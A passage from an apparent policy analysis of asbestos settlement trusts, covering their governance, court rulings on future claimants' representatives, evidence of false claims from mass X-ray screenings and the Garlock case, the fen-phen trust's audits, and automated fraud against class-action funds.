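Those two bodies have equal power. Both must consent to changes in the payment percentage, to any other change in the trust agreement or the trust distribution procedures, such as the list of recognized diseases, and to the choice of a new trustee. Each can hire its own lawyers and forecasters at the trust's expense, and they can take disputes they cannot resolve to the bankruptcy court. Neither can spend the trust's money on its own authority, but either can keep the existing terms in place by refusing consent.

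These terms vary between trusts. In 2023, the sole trustee of the Celotex trust, which pays claims over a building-materials company's asbestos products, cut the trust's payment percentage after "consultation" with the two bodies (Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust, *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments*, 2023). That year, the trustee of the APG trust, which pays asbestos claims against another company, raised its percentage "with the consent" of both (APG Asbestos Trust, *APG Trust Notice of Payment Percentage Increase*, 2023).

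The consent rule also covers how trusts check for bad claims. Nearly all of the 52 sets of distribution procedures that GAO read provided for audits, but under them trustees needed the consent of the advisory committee and the future claimants' representative to devise ways to test medical evidence. Law firms that file claims can therefore veto methods of checking them through the committee.

### Supervision from outside

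The lack of outside supervision that GAO found begins before a judge approves the plan. The US Trustee (the Justice Department official who supervises bankruptcy cases) checks that the plan complies with the bankruptcy code but generally does not examine the terms the parties negotiated for running the trust.

After approval, the main safeguard is the annual financial report. All 44 trust agreements that GAO reviewed required one, but GAO could obtain only 47 of the 58 reports due for 2010, and judges told its staff that courts may have sealed some reports. RAND found that the trusts do not follow a common set of accounting rules, which makes them difficult to compare. Outsiders cannot work out how much one person received from all the trusts combined. The Manville trust used to give researchers data on individual claims but had stopped by 2010.

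In 2010 the Institute for Legal Reform, the US Chamber of Commerce's lobbying arm on litigation, proposed that trusts report every claim and payment to the courts each quarter. The institute speaks for businesses that asbestos claimants sue, and better information about claimants would help those businesses in court. A subcommittee of the federal judiciary's rules committee doubted that the courts could require these reports once a bankruptcy plan was in force, and suggested that Congress could change the law instead.

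Some trusts have since moved to keep less information. Trusts for W.R. Grace, Owens Corning and other companies gave notice in January 2025 that they would destroy records, and in April they began with the records of claimants paid at least ten years earlier, according to the National Law Review. Another policy would have deleted information older than a year. Companies facing asbestos suits challenged it. Bloomberg Law's *Asbestos Settlement Trusts Must Face Suit Over Data Retention* (2025) reported that a Delaware judge refused to dismiss their case in October 2025. The trusts appealed.

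Trusts may have a good reason to delete files. One trust told GAO that it had spent $1 million on lawyers over a single demand for its records, money that would otherwise have gone to claimants. But old claim files are also the best evidence of whether a trust applied its tests properly. The companies that challenged the deletion want the files for their own defense and have no duty to the claimants.

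### The argument that claimants' lawyers have captured the trusts

Critics of the trusts argue that the lawyers who file claims also approve the rules for paying them. The large trusts paid out $3.34 billion in 2008, so at the typical fee of a quarter, claimants' lawyers may have earned more than $800 million from them that year. The trusts' running costs totaled $149 million. Committee members commonly receive $450 to $500 an hour, which is a minor incentive compared with the fees.

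A law firm might have 5,000 clients whose claims against one trust are worth $40,000 each. At a payment percentage of 20 percent, the trust pays them $40 million, of which the firm keeps $10 million. At 25 percent, the firm keeps $12.5 million. The extra payments come out of money for people who have not yet fallen ill, whom another firm may represent. Looser tests for claims also raise a firm's fees.

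Judge Cheryl Krause of the Third Circuit described the same conflict in *In re: Imerys Talc America* (Krause, 2022). Present claimants have little reason to care whether a trust pays fraudulent claims, she wrote, because the money is unlikely to run out before they are paid. They may even prefer light checks, which get them paid sooner. People who will fall ill years later need strict checks. Krause described these incentives but did not find that any trust had acted on them.

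Defenders of the trusts reply that the lawyers on the committee represent the beneficiaries. A lawyer who wins a higher payment percentage for 5,000 sick people is doing her job, and the future claimants' representative is there to oppose the increase. A firm that expects to file asbestos claims for another twenty years also has some interest in keeping the trust solvent. This is a good answer to the charge that lawyers exploit their present clients, but it leaves future claimants dependent on one person.

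The best-known argument for the trusts is their low cost. RAND found that 95 percent of the trusts' spending in 2008 went to claimants and their lawyers, compared with 69 percent of spending on lawsuits. If the lawyers took a quarter of those payments, claimants would receive about 71 cents of each dollar the trusts spent and 52 cents of each dollar spent on lawsuits. The finding that trusts cost less is somewhat more credible because it hardly suited RAND's sponsors.

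However, 2008 was an unusually busy year. The trusts' share was 71 to 75 percent in 2006, when several large trusts had recently opened and were paying few claims, and 87 or 88 percent in 2007. More importantly, a low cost per dollar is not evidence against capture, because a trust that paid every claim without reading it would have almost no running costs and its share would be close to 100 percent.

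The kinds of illness that trusts pay for provide mixed evidence about who controls them. Noncancerous conditions received 64 percent of the Manville trust's payments between 1995 and 2000. Among the ten trusts that published figures, the share paid for these conditions fell from 45 percent in 2007 to 34 percent in 2008. Law firms with thousands of mildly ill clients would hardly have accepted rules that moved money toward cancer patients if they had full control. Yet economists who had worked with asbestos defendants estimated that noncancerous claims received less than 10 percent of compensation in the courts by 2006. By that estimate, the trusts still paid a much larger share to these claims than the courts did.

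This evidence shows that the protection of future claimants depends heavily on who represents them, though it does not show that committee members knowingly sacrificed those claimants.

### Why one lawyer should not represent both groups

Before asbestos companies turned to bankruptcy in large numbers, they tried to settle present and future claims through class actions. The Supreme Court rejected two of these settlements for reasons that are also relevant to the trusts.

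*Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a payment schedule that twenty companies had negotiated with a group of claimants' lawyers. It would bind people who had been exposed to asbestos but had not yet sued, some of whom were already ill while others felt well. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the sick wanted large payments immediately, while the healthy needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. The schedule had no adjustment for inflation. Each plaintiff representing the class had acted for everyone in it, so nobody had bargained for the healthy alone. Ginsburg relied partly on the Second Circuit's 1992 ruling against the first Manville rescue. She accepted that a national claims system might be the fairest way to compensate asbestos victims, but Congress has never created one.

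*Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) concerned a $1.535 billion class settlement, nearly all of it from the insurers of Fibreboard, a maker of building materials. Some of the lawyers for the class were also settling about 45,000 existing claims against the company. The clients with those claims would be paid in full only if the class settlement succeeded or Fibreboard won a dispute with its insurers. The lawyers therefore had a strong reason to accept any class settlement that a judge might approve, even if future victims could have done better. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice David Souter, held that present and future claimants needed separate lawyers.

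Section 524(g) partly addresses this objection by requiring the court to appoint a representative for future claimants. But a trust usually has only one advisory committee for all its present claimants, from people with mesothelioma to people with mild scarring. The Second Circuit had wanted separate representatives for the sick and the less sick. The firms on the committee may also have been settling thousands of claims with the same company while negotiating the trust's rules, as the lawyers in *Ortiz* were.

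### How the future claimants' representative gets the job

Section 524(g) sets out no procedure for finding a future claimants' representative. Companies have filled the gap by choosing a candidate themselves.

In late 2018, Imerys, which mined and processed talc, engaged Patton to negotiate for future claimants. The company paid his fees, and he hired his own law firm, Young Conaway, to advise him. Under his contract, his "sole responsibility and loyalty" was to future claimants, and Imerys would propose him to the court once it filed for bankruptcy. Imerys filed in February 2019, when it was facing suits from more than 14,000 claimants, and proposed him as agreed.

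This arrangement lets negotiations begin early, and the candidate may know the field very well. But the company that owes future claimants money makes the initial choice of their chief protector. The company needs the claimants' lawyers to support its plan, so it has reason to prefer someone those lawyers find easy to work with. A representative who blocked deals might not be nominated again. This is an inference from the incentives, and the Imerys case produced no evidence that Patton acted on them.

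The Justice Department began to contest these nominations in 2018, when the US Trustee opposed the candidate proposed by Duro Dyne, a maker of parts for heating and ventilation ducts. The bankruptcy court appointed him anyway, and a federal district court in New Jersey upheld the appointment in 2019. The district court required only that a representative be "disinterested". This weak test excludes creditors, recent employees and people with a stake opposed to the bankruptcy estate, but it does not require loyalty to future claimants.

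In the Imerys case, the US Trustee argued that the judge should give no special weight to the company's nominee, Patton, and should hold a hearing to consider other candidates. Five insurers also objected, saying that Patton's earlier work for Imerys compromised his independence. The bankruptcy judge noticed that Patton's firm, Young Conaway, was representing insurance companies in a separate dispute over asbestos coverage, and that two of them had insured Imerys, and asked for more information. Patton had never worked on the coverage dispute, his firm had separated the two teams, and the insurers had signed a waiver that covered such conflicts. The judge appointed him in June 2019.

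The Third Circuit upheld the appointment in June 2022 but rejected the weak test, which required only that the representative be "disinterested." Krause wrote that Congress used that word in other parts of the bankruptcy code but not in the provision on future claimants' representatives. The test suits people who must be neutral because they serve the whole bankruptcy estate, whereas a future claimants' representative argues for one side. Under the court's standard, the representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, owe undivided loyalty to future claimants, and be able to argue effectively for them.

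The ruling changed the standard more than the practice. The court prescribed no selection process, so a judge may still consider only the company's nominee if the judge has enough information to assess that person. A conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate either. Krause noted that there were few experienced representatives and that their firms would naturally also have worked on asbestos insurance, so a strict rule would exclude the most effective people. This is reasonable, but the pool of candidates will stay small if courts keep choosing from the same group.

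The case also shows who is likely to object to a poor choice. Future claimants cannot, because they do not know they will have claims. The insurers who objected would have to help pay for the trust, and the court suspected that they were using the conflict to delay the plan. It dismissed four of the six insurers from the appeal because the conflict did not affect them. The US Trustee had no money at stake, but its role in a trust largely ends when the bankruptcy does. Section 524(g) does not require the representative to stay on after the bankruptcy, though every trust that RAND examined had kept the post.

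### Payment percentages as a test

If present claimants' lawyers usually got their way, trusts would tend to set their payment percentages too high at first and cut them later. The Manville trust did this when it cut its percentage from 10 to 5. In 2010 many of the large trusts paid less than 25 percent of a claim's value, and another group paid roughly 40 to 60 percent. Only one had a payment percentage above 60, and it had paid no claims by the end of 2008.

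The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust cut its payment percentage from 8 to 7 percent in June 2023, so the payment on a $100,000 claim fell from $8,000 to $7,000. Three months later, the APG Asbestos Trust raised its percentage from 4.5 to 5.3 percent, which added $800 to the payment on a claim of the same value. The increase suggests that APG's trustee had previously been cautious enough to leave room for it. Two trusts are too few to establish a trend, and forecasting errors can lead to cuts even when nobody has favored present claimants.

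The rules for correcting mistakes may cause some of the bias. Nobody has to repay the Manville trust after it cuts its payment percentage, so lawyers can press for a high one without risking their present clients' money.

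## False and inconsistent claims on the asbestos trusts

A trust also loses money meant for future claimants when it pays people it owes nothing. Critics of the trusts use the word "fraud" for three separate problems. A claimant may submit false medical evidence when he is healthy or has a milder disease than he claims. He may be ill but give a false history of exposure to a company's asbestos. Or he may tell a trust something that conflicts with what he tells a court or another trust. In that case at least one statement is wrong, but if it is the one he made in court, the trust may have paid a valid claim.

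### X-rays in parking lots

Law firms found many of their clients with noncancerous conditions through mass screenings. Judge Janis Jack (2005) gives the fullest description of how these screenings worked in *In re Silica Products Liability Litigation*. Jack, a federal judge in Texas, was handling more than 10,000 claims over silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling dust from sand or rock, and heard testimony from the screeners and their doctors.

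A company called N&M had helped generate about 6,757 of the claims. Its two owners had no medical training and had set it up in the 1990s, when law firms wanted asbestos cases. N&M parked a van with an X-ray machine outside a hotel, store or restaurant. A doctor read each film and examined the person for about two minutes. When N&M worked from a client list supplied by the law firm Campbell Cherry, it received $750 for each person who was diagnosed with silicosis and signed up with the firm, and nothing for anyone else. Campbell Cherry had about 4,256 plaintiffs in the litigation, so N&M probably earned about $3.2 million from that firm.

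N&M lost money on every healthy person it X-rayed, so it had a strong financial interest in finding disease. Taking X-rays in a van is not improper in itself, and a federal health agency does it too.

### The Manville trust's audit

In the 1990s, the Manville trust audited whether its claimants were as ill as they said, using a standard that the trust itself called friendly to claimants. In the first phase, the auditors concluded that 41 percent of the claimants had no disease or a less severe one than they had claimed, according to Orrick's *Insights And Inconsistencies* (2016). Orrick is a law firm that acted in the Garlock bankruptcy, the source of the best-known evidence of contradictory claims. Among the ten doctors whom claimants' law firms used most, the average failure rate was 63 percent, according to a trust memorandum described by Law Journal Newsletters (2003).

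The trustees spent about a year negotiating the design of the audit with claimants' lawyers. In 1998 they decided to demand X-rays from everyone who claimed for asbestosis and to check all of them. A Baltimore law firm soon sued, arguing that the trust's settlement did not authorize the audits. In April 1999 Weinstein, the judge who had approved that settlement, indicated from the bench that he was leaning toward the firm. The parties then settled the lawsuit, and the audits ended. Orrick describes Weinstein's view as a holding, but according to the earlier account the case ended before he ruled.

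According to Austern's figures, claims on the trust rose from 31,733 in 1999 to 58,041 in 2000. The end of the audits may have encouraged some of these claims, but the timing is weak evidence of this because filings had also reached 51,057 in 1996, well before the lawsuit.

### Reading the same films twice

In 2004 Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a more direct test of the medical evidence. They collected 551 chest X-rays that claimants' lawyers had used in lawsuits. The lawyers had already had each one read by a B reader of their choosing, a doctor federally certified to read X-rays for dust diseases. Six chest specialists then reread the films, 492 of which were included in the analysis.

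The lawyers' readers had found abnormalities in the lung tissue in 95.9 percent of the 492 films. The six specialists found them in 4.5 percent of their 2,952 readings, according to *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The specialists also rejected 5 percent of the films as unreadable, while the lawyers' readers had rejected none.

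The high first figure means little by itself because the researchers had collected films that the lawyers' readers had called positive. The informative result is that few of those findings were confirmed. Doctors often disagree about faint marks on a chest X-ray, but an editorial published with the study put the usual variation at about 30 percent, which would have left most of the positive readings unchanged. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) reported that the researchers concluded the gap was too large to be ordinary disagreement between readers.

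David Setter, a lawyer who defended asbestos companies, helped start the project, according to AuntMinnie's *The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers*. That calls for some caution, although the six specialists were also certified B readers. The more serious limitation is that the films came from lawsuits and from readers the lawyers had picked. The study therefore shows that these diagnoses were very poor, but not what share of all trust claims rested on similar ones.

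### Two diseases in the same lungs

In Jack's silica case, the defendants compared the names of the plaintiffs N&M had screened with the Manville trust's records. At least 4,031 of the 6,757, or about 60 percent, had also claimed for asbestosis. Specialists testified that the two diseases look different on an X-ray and that they had rarely or never seen a patient with both.

Dr. Ray Harron had read X-rays of 1,807 of these plaintiffs for asbestos cases before the end of 2000, and in 99 percent of them he found only the irregular marks typical of asbestosis. When he later read X-rays of the same people for the silica cases, he found the round marks typical of silicosis in all of them. Scars of either kind are permanent. Harron attributed the difference to normal variation in one doctor's readings, but after more examples he asked for a lawyer and did not return to the witness stand. He also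 admitted that secretaries had written reports from the marks he made on a form and stamped his name on them, and that he had not read the reports.

Another reader, James Ballard, gave a possible explanation for some of the errors. He said he was more likely to see the marks of asbestosis when a firm told him to look for them, and that he looked harder for the marks of silicosis when it told him about silica. A doctor could reach a false diagnosis this way without consciously lying, but this explains Ballard's own results less well. He gave 80 percent of his positive films the mildest possible positive rating, and a former head of the federal program for B readers testified that such uniformity defied "all statistical logic".

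Jack concluded that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money", as quoted by Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2005), a law firm that defends companies. But the comparison does not show which of a person's two diagnoses was false. Some of the 4,031 may have had asbestosis and a false silica claim, in which case the Manville trust owed them money. Jack lacked jurisdiction over most of the lawsuits and sent them back to state courts. In the one case where she could impose a penalty, she ordered the plaintiffs' law firm to pay 1 percent of the defendants' costs, or about $8,250 by her estimate.

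The effect on the trusts was larger. In September 2005 the company that managed the Manville trust's claims announced that it would no longer accept reports from the doctors and screening companies in Jack's ruling. Harron alone had diagnosed asbestosis in more than 50,000 Manville claimants, according to a news article that the claimants' law firm Waters Kraus (2005) reposted. If half of those diagnoses were wrong and each claimant received only $600, which was 5 percent of the trust's lowest scheduled value, the trust would have lost $15 million. That would have paid 1,500 people with mesothelioma at the 2002 rate of $10,000 each.

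Few people faced consequences. Prosecutors in New York had convened a grand jury to investigate possible fraud in the silica claims, according to the law firm K&L Gates. Six years after Jack's ruling, Brickman (2011), a law professor and persistent critic of asbestos lawyers, told a House committee that state and federal authorities had completely failed to prosecute the doctors, and that the evidence was strong enough to do so. But prosecutors would have had to prove that a doctor knew his readings were false, and Ballard's account shows how a doctor might respond to that charge. Medical evidence in the fen-phen trust raised similar problems.

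### What the Garlock judge found

Mesothelioma is much harder to fake than mild scarring, so disputes over mesothelioma claims usually concern how the person was exposed. The main evidence comes from the bankruptcy of Garlock Sealing Technologies, which made asbestos gaskets, the seals between sections of pipe. Garlock usually argued in its defense that a sick pipefitter had breathed far more dust from other companies' insulation. By the early 2000s most of the insulation makers had gone bankrupt, and plaintiffs often no longer reported exposure to their products.

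Judge George Hodges had to estimate what Garlock owed to people with mesothelioma (*In re Garlock Sealing Technologies, LLC*, 2014). He let Garlock obtain full evidence about 15 closed cases in which it had paid large sums. In all 15, the plaintiff or his lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other products. On average, the plaintiffs disclosed about two exposures to bankrupt companies' products during the lawsuit and then claimed from about 19 trusts set up for such companies.

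Some of the contradictions were blatant. A former Navy machinist's mate in California won $9 million from Garlock after his lawyers told the jury that his submarine had no Unibestos insulation. Seven months earlier, the same lawyers had voted on his behalf in the bankruptcy of Unibestos's maker, certifying under penalty of perjury that he had been exposed to Unibestos. In a Philadelphia case, a shipyard worker's lawyers wrote that he had no personal knowledge of exposure to any bankrupt company's products. Six weeks earlier, he had sworn that he regularly breathed dust from Owens Corning pipe covering.

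Plaintiffs can, without lying, wait until a lawsuit is over to file trust claims. One lawyer testified that his duty was to get his clients as much money as possible, which meant suing solvent companies first. The delay becomes dishonest when a plaintiff denies under oath an exposure that he has already described, or plans to describe, to a trust.

### Why 15 cases cannot give a rate

Garlock had settled about 20,000 mesothelioma cases. If it chose 15 it already had reason to suspect, all 15 would show misconduct whether the total number of cases with misconduct was 20 or 10,000. Hodges acknowledged that the cases were not a random sample, but he found it persuasive that every one of them showed misconduct.

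Garlock also identified 205 cases in which a plaintiff's answers conflicted with his trust claims or bankruptcy votes. With the original 15, that makes 220, or about 1.1 percent of the 20,000. This is a minimum, because Garlock could not search most of the files. Hodges found misrepresented exposure in almost half of 161 cases in which Garlock had paid at least $250,000. This is the closest his decision comes to giving a rate, but it covers only the most expensive cases, where a plaintiff had the most to gain from hiding other exposures.

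Hodges estimated Garlock's liability at $125 million, with $25 million for pending claims and $100 million for future ones. Lawyers for the present and future claimants had argued for $1 billion to $1.3 billion, based on Garlock's past settlements. He rejected those settlements as a guide partly because withheld evidence had inflated them. He also thought Garlock had paid weak claims to avoid the expense and risk of a trial, and that its gaskets had released relatively little asbestos of a less dangerous type. Hodges did not separate these effects, so the gap of about $1 billion between his estimate and the claimants' does not measure fraud. Garlock had proposed a fund of $270 million. Later in 2014 Hodges refused the claimants' request to reopen the case and hear more evidence, according to Claims Journal (2014).

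Hodges's reasoning partly supports the trusts. He believed that people who handled Garlock's gaskets had breathed much more asbestos from insulation than from the gaskets, which is what many of them told the insulation makers' trusts. If he was right, most of those trust claims were probably valid, and the false statements were the ones made in court, which cost Garlock and its insurers money.

### How often claim forms contradict each other

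False exposure histories harm the trusts when claimants shape them to suit each trust's rules. In *Kananian v. Lorillard Tobacco*, the plaintiff collected money from the Manville and Celotex trusts, then denied in court that he had used either company's products. His claim forms also contradicted one another, so some of the trusts had probably received false information.

Orrick tried to find out how common this was after the court made the Garlock claimants' questionnaires public. Its lawyers identified 961 files likely to include details of exposure and drew 100 at random. In 69, the claimant had not listed every workplace with every trust, and in 55 the dates of employment differed between forms. Neither finding is very damaging, because trusts do not ask for every workplace and few people remember exact dates from the 1960s.

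Orrick classed the inconsistencies in 21 of the files as serious. One claimant was listed as having lung cancer on one form and mesothelioma on the others. Another was listed as working in Minneapolis and Pennsylvania at the same time. A third reported exposure in the year he was born. The list also includes weaker examples, such as a man who said he began work at a naval station at 15, which was possible in 1953.

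This sample was random, so it is better evidence of frequency than Garlock's 15 cases. With a sample of 100, the true share of such files among the 961 could plausibly be from about 14 to 30 percent. But these were claimants against one company, and the sample shows contradictions between forms, which Orrick conceded loose rules could explain as well as fabrication could. Some may be clerical mistakes by law firms that file thousands of forms. Measuring fraud would require checking the forms against employment records, which is getting harder because some trusts began destroying old claim files in 2025.

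### The defense of the trusts

However, GAO reported that the trusts' own audits had found no fraud. Of the 11 trusts whose officials GAO interviewed, two reviewed random and targeted samples of processed claims. One looked for groups of claimants with the same birth date, disease and law firm, in case some of them did not exist. Officials at five said they followed court cases for signs that a lawyer or claimant was unreliable.

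These checks could catch an invented person or a missing document but were poorly suited to catching a real patient with a false work history. GAO also relied on what officials told it and did not examine the claims itself. The audits are evidence that the trusts followed their rules, which the claimants' lawyers on the advisory committees had to approve.

Claimants' lawyers argue that one worker can have valid claims on many trusts, since each trust pays only for its own company's share of the harm. The federal judges' subcommittee that considered stricter reporting in 2011 agreed that multiple payments do not by themselves show anything improper. By this argument, the average of 19 trust claims per plaintiff in the Garlock case is unremarkable, but that does not excuse plaintiffs who denied in court the exposures they had claimed to the trusts.

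The lawyers also object to opening the files to outsiders. A claim form may contain a medical history, and about two-thirds of the trust distribution procedures that GAO reviewed include a promise to keep it confidential. The trusts treat a claim as a settlement negotiation, which courts normally keep private, and say that a defendant who needs a person's file can get a subpoena for it. Before releasing anything, the trusts notify the claimant, who can object.

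A subpoena works reasonably well when a company knows whose file to ask for and the person has already filed. It fails if he postpones his trust claims until after the trial, because there is nothing to subpoena. It also doesn't help anyone find patterns across thousands of claims. In one dispute, some parties wanted indefinite access to lists of claimants from older asbestos bankruptcies, both to look for fraud and to help with lobbying. The bankruptcy court allowed limited access for investigating fraud, according to Goldberg Segalla's *2018 End of Year Compendium* (2018). That seems a sensible limit, since people looking for contradictory claims need the names but don't need them made public.

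### Remedies and their results

Refusing reports from discredited doctors was probably the most direct remedy, and the Manville trust could do it without new legislation. But it protects a trust only after someone else has exposed the doctors. Jack's ruling depended on defendants who had money at stake and could question witnesses.

States have concentrated on contradictions between lawsuits and trust claims. Ohio passed the first major disclosure law in 2012, and more than a dozen states have adopted similar ones. These laws generally require a plaintiff to disclose his trust claims before an asbestos trial, and many let a defendant ask for a delay if the plaintiff has not filed trust claims that he could make. They would have made the conduct in Garlock's 15 cases much riskier. They do little to protect the trusts, because they don't require a trust to check a claimant's story and don't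 apply to claimants who never sue. There is little public evidence of how much these laws have reduced false claims.

The Furthering Asbestos Claim Transparency Act, first introduced in Congress in 2012, would have required each trust to make quarterly public reports of the claims it received and the basis for its payments. The bill was still stalled in 2019, according to Amy Vulpio's *Garlock Five Years Later*. She wrote the article to advise defendants and insurers, who favored the bill.

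In September 2018, after 20 state attorneys general had asked for action and cited Garlock, the Justice Department announced an initiative on asbestos trusts. As part of it, the department opposed companies' nominees for future claimants' representative, arguing that the nominees belonged to a closed group that had failed to prevent fraud at earlier trusts. Judges appointed the nominees in all four cases Vulpio describes, often because a new search would delay the plan and cost money.

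The department had more success when it objected to particular rules. In the bankruptcy of Maremont, a maker of car parts, the judge had the company rewrite its trust distribution procedures to require more information from claimants and let the trust ask for more at its discretion. The department also won changes in the Duro Dyne case. Unlike the state laws, these terms address false exposure histories when a trust decides whether to pay, though their effect depends on whether trustees use them.

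The issue of fraudulent claims reached the Supreme Court indirectly, through the bankruptcy of Kaiser Gypsum, which made building products containing asbestos. Its insurer, Truck Insurance Exchange, had to defend the company against covered claims and pay up to $500,000 on each. Under the bankruptcy plan, people without insured claims would go to a trust, which required them to disclose their claims against other companies and trusts. People with insured claims would sue in court as before, without having to make the same disclosures under the plan. Truck objected that the lack of disclosure exposed it to fraudulent claims.

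Kaiser Gypsum had little reason to fight for stricter terms, since it paid only a $5,000 deductible on each insured claim, and claimants' lawyers had no reason to want them. The lower courts refused to hear an objection from Truck, its insurer, because they found that the plan left Truck's obligations under the insurance policies unchanged. In *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Gypsum* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an insurer with financial responsibility for the claims may take part in the case, even if the plan does not alter its contract.

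The decision lets insurers, who have a strong motive to catch false claims, object to a plan before it takes effect. Insurers also want to pay as little as possible on valid claims, so future claimants cannot rely on them as allies. The Court decided only that Truck could object, and left open whether the plan needed the disclosures Truck wanted.

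## The fen-phen trust and recent class-action funds: what checking claims costs

The asbestos trusts mostly checked claims lightly. The AHP Settlement Trust, which paid users of the diet drugs known as fen-phen, began by auditing a sample of claims and ended up auditing all of them. American Home Products, which had bought the maker of the Dalkon Shield, sold half of the fen-phen combination as Pondimin and Redux. Both drugs came off the market in 1997 after doctors linked them to heart-valve damage and a fatal lung disease. In *Brown v. American Home Products Corporation* (Bechtle, 2000), a federal judge in Philadelphia approved a nationwide class settlement, and the company, soon renamed Wyeth, funded the trust.

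### Payment on the strength of an ultrasound

A heart valve that doesn't close fully lets blood leak backward. Doctors measure the leak on an echocardiogram, an ultrasound video of the beating heart. Under the settlement, a leak through the mitral valve counted as moderate if the backward jet covered at least 20 percent of the left atrium, the chamber behind the valve. The doctor had to trace both the jet and the atrium on a moving image, so a generous tracing could make a mild leak count as moderate.

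A claimant sent the trust a form on which a doctor certified the reading. Tables called matrices then set the payment by the severity and length of the illness and the claimant's age, according to an appeals court opinion published by FindLaw. The trust expected its serious claims to average about $400,000.

The trust had to accept a doctor's finding if it had a "reasonable medical basis", even if another doctor would have read the ultrasound differently. The settlement required the trust to audit 15 percent of claims, according to a Third Circuit ruling. For each audit, an independent heart specialist reviewed the claimant's medical history and ultrasound, and the trust checked the claim form for deliberate misstatements.

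### The claims of 2002

Law firms organized ultrasounds for their clients on a large scale, much as they had organized X-rays for asbestos claims. Grossi and Duncan, who wrote for a law firm that defends companies, said in *Litigation-Driven 'Medical' Screenings* (2005) that the doctors were diagnosing people who were not being treated for any medical problem. Most of the doctors admitted that lawyers controlled the screenings and used them only to support lawsuits. Screening was not improper in itself, since a leaking valve can go unnoticed for years and the settlement paid nobody without an ultrasound.

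The trust had expected 5,000 serious claims, costing about $2 billion. It received 17,000 between February and August 2002 and expected 35,000 by the end of the year. Paying all 35,000 would have cost $14 billion, almost all of the $14.6 billion that Wyeth had set aside, according to *Court Finds Fen-Phen Claims 'Medically Unreasonable'*, California Healthline's summary of newspaper reports.

In November 2002 Judge Harvey Bartle, who by then was supervising the settlement, found that 78 claimants represented by two New York law firms had not shown the valve damage that the firms' two doctors had diagnosed, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Mass Tort Medicine Men* (2003). One doctor had received $725,000 for reading 725 ultrasounds. The other earned a $1,500 bonus for each reading that qualified a client for payment.

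The doctor who was paid per reading found moderate to severe mitral leaks in 60 to 70 percent of the firms' cases. In an earlier study of fen-phen patients, she and other independent reviewers had found them in 5 percent, according to Medical Economics' *Do these doctors give medicine black eye*. The comparison exaggerates the problem if the firms sent her only ultrasounds that already looked bad. Bartle's finding on the 78 claims is stronger evidence because it concerned the ultrasounds themselves.

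Auditing 15 percent of claims was too little to deter a firm from filing baseless ones. Suppose a firm files 1,000 baseless claims, and the trust audits 150 of them at random and rejects every one. The other 850 still bring in $340 million at $400,000 each, while the readings cost the firm about $1 million at $1,000 each. A sample audit deters such a firm only if the trust examines the rest of its claims when one fails.

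Bartle suspended payment on every pending claim from the two firms or their two doctors until the trust had audited it. In 2002 he also ordered the trust to audit all claims for medical reasonableness.

### Auditing everyone

The Third Circuit described one such audit in 2008. A woman named Patterson submitted a heart ultrasound that her doctor read as showing a moderate leak. The trust's specialist found no reasonable medical basis for that reading, and the trust denied her claim. It then had to ask the district court to order her to show why she should be paid. She lost and appealed, so three federal appeals judges had to consider the dispute, although the settlement was meant to spare the courts such cases.

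The trust could still reject a claim that had passed an audit. Its own specialist had accepted a claim from a woman named Lassetter. The district court was by then "inundated with fraudulent benefits claims", in the words of the Third Circuit, and ordered a second review to find out whether claimants had deliberately misrepresented their tests. The trust then rejected Lassetter's claim. A second review makes sense when auditors had checked only whether a reading was defensible, but it also meant that honest claimants could not rely on a favorable audit.

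The delays affected people with valid claims too. *Fen-Phen Again* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2003) reports that a New York law firm sued in November 2003, alleging that a new scheme by the trustees could delay or deny payment to nearly 83,000 users, including some whose claims the trust had already approved. That figure is the firm's allegation, and the firm had clients waiting for money. But the audits did keep some claims open for a very long time. In October 2016, sixteen years after the settlement, Bartle was still deciding whether one user's estate had a reasonable medical basis for its claim (*Memorandum in Support of Separate Pretrial Order*, 2016).

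In 2005 Bartle approved the settlement's Seventh Amendment, which moved the two lowest of the five levels of injury out of the trust. Wyeth agreed to put $1.275 billion into a separate fund, to be shared by people at those levels who passed a medical review. Most of the doubtful claims had been at the lower levels, where a moderate leak could be enough to qualify. After the change, a false claim at those levels would reduce payments to other people with milder conditions, but it could no longer use up money meant for people who needed heart surgery.

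Auditing every claim made financial sense for the AHP trust despite the delay, because each claim was large. If one claim in ten is false and the average payment is $400,000, checking every file saves an average of $40,000 per file, far more than a specialist charges to read an ultrasound. In a fund that pays $30 per person, checking saves an average of at most $27 per claim even if nine claims in ten are false, so the fund cannot afford to have a person examine each file closely.

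### Claims filed by software

Small payments now attract false claims on a scale that the AHP trust never faced, because software can fill in online forms at almost no cost. Multiple filing predates the recent surge. In a settlement that a California court approved in 2017, nearly 5,500 claims came from one internet address and nearly 1,000 listed the same single-family house, according to Foley & Lardner's *A Trap for the Unwary*. Jones Day's *Rising Fraudulent Claims Submitted to Class Action Settlement Funds Heighten Settlement Risk* (2024) says one claims administrator reported 80 million fraudulent claims in 2023, an increase of 19,000 percent since 2021, and links the rise to payment through services such as PayPal and Venmo. Both law firms defend companies.

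Such totals can mislead, because blocking a million automated attempts may cost little more than blocking a thousand. The false claims that get past the first filter matter more. The best record of these comes from a $27.5 million settlement with Thomson Reuters, which had sold access to Californians' personal information through the CLEAR database. About 40 million people were eligible. The administrator, Angeion, blocked 21.6 million claims submitted by software and let 709,785 through. It expected to approve only 125,000 to 150,000 of those, according to the *Joint Status Report Regarding Settlement Administration* that lawyers for both sides filed with the court (Mura, Fahringer and colleagues, 2024).

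By late November 2024 the fund had received about 400,000 claims. That was 1 percent of the class, within the 1 to 2.5 percent that the lawyers had forecast. Angeion then found that about 330,000 of the claims were suspicious. These had all passed its automated screening, and the people behind them had changed their methods to get around the screening. If Angeion had paid all 400,000 claims, each would have received about $48, the top of the range that the lawyers had advertised. The payments would have looked normal, but more than 80 percent of the money would have gone to suspicious claims.

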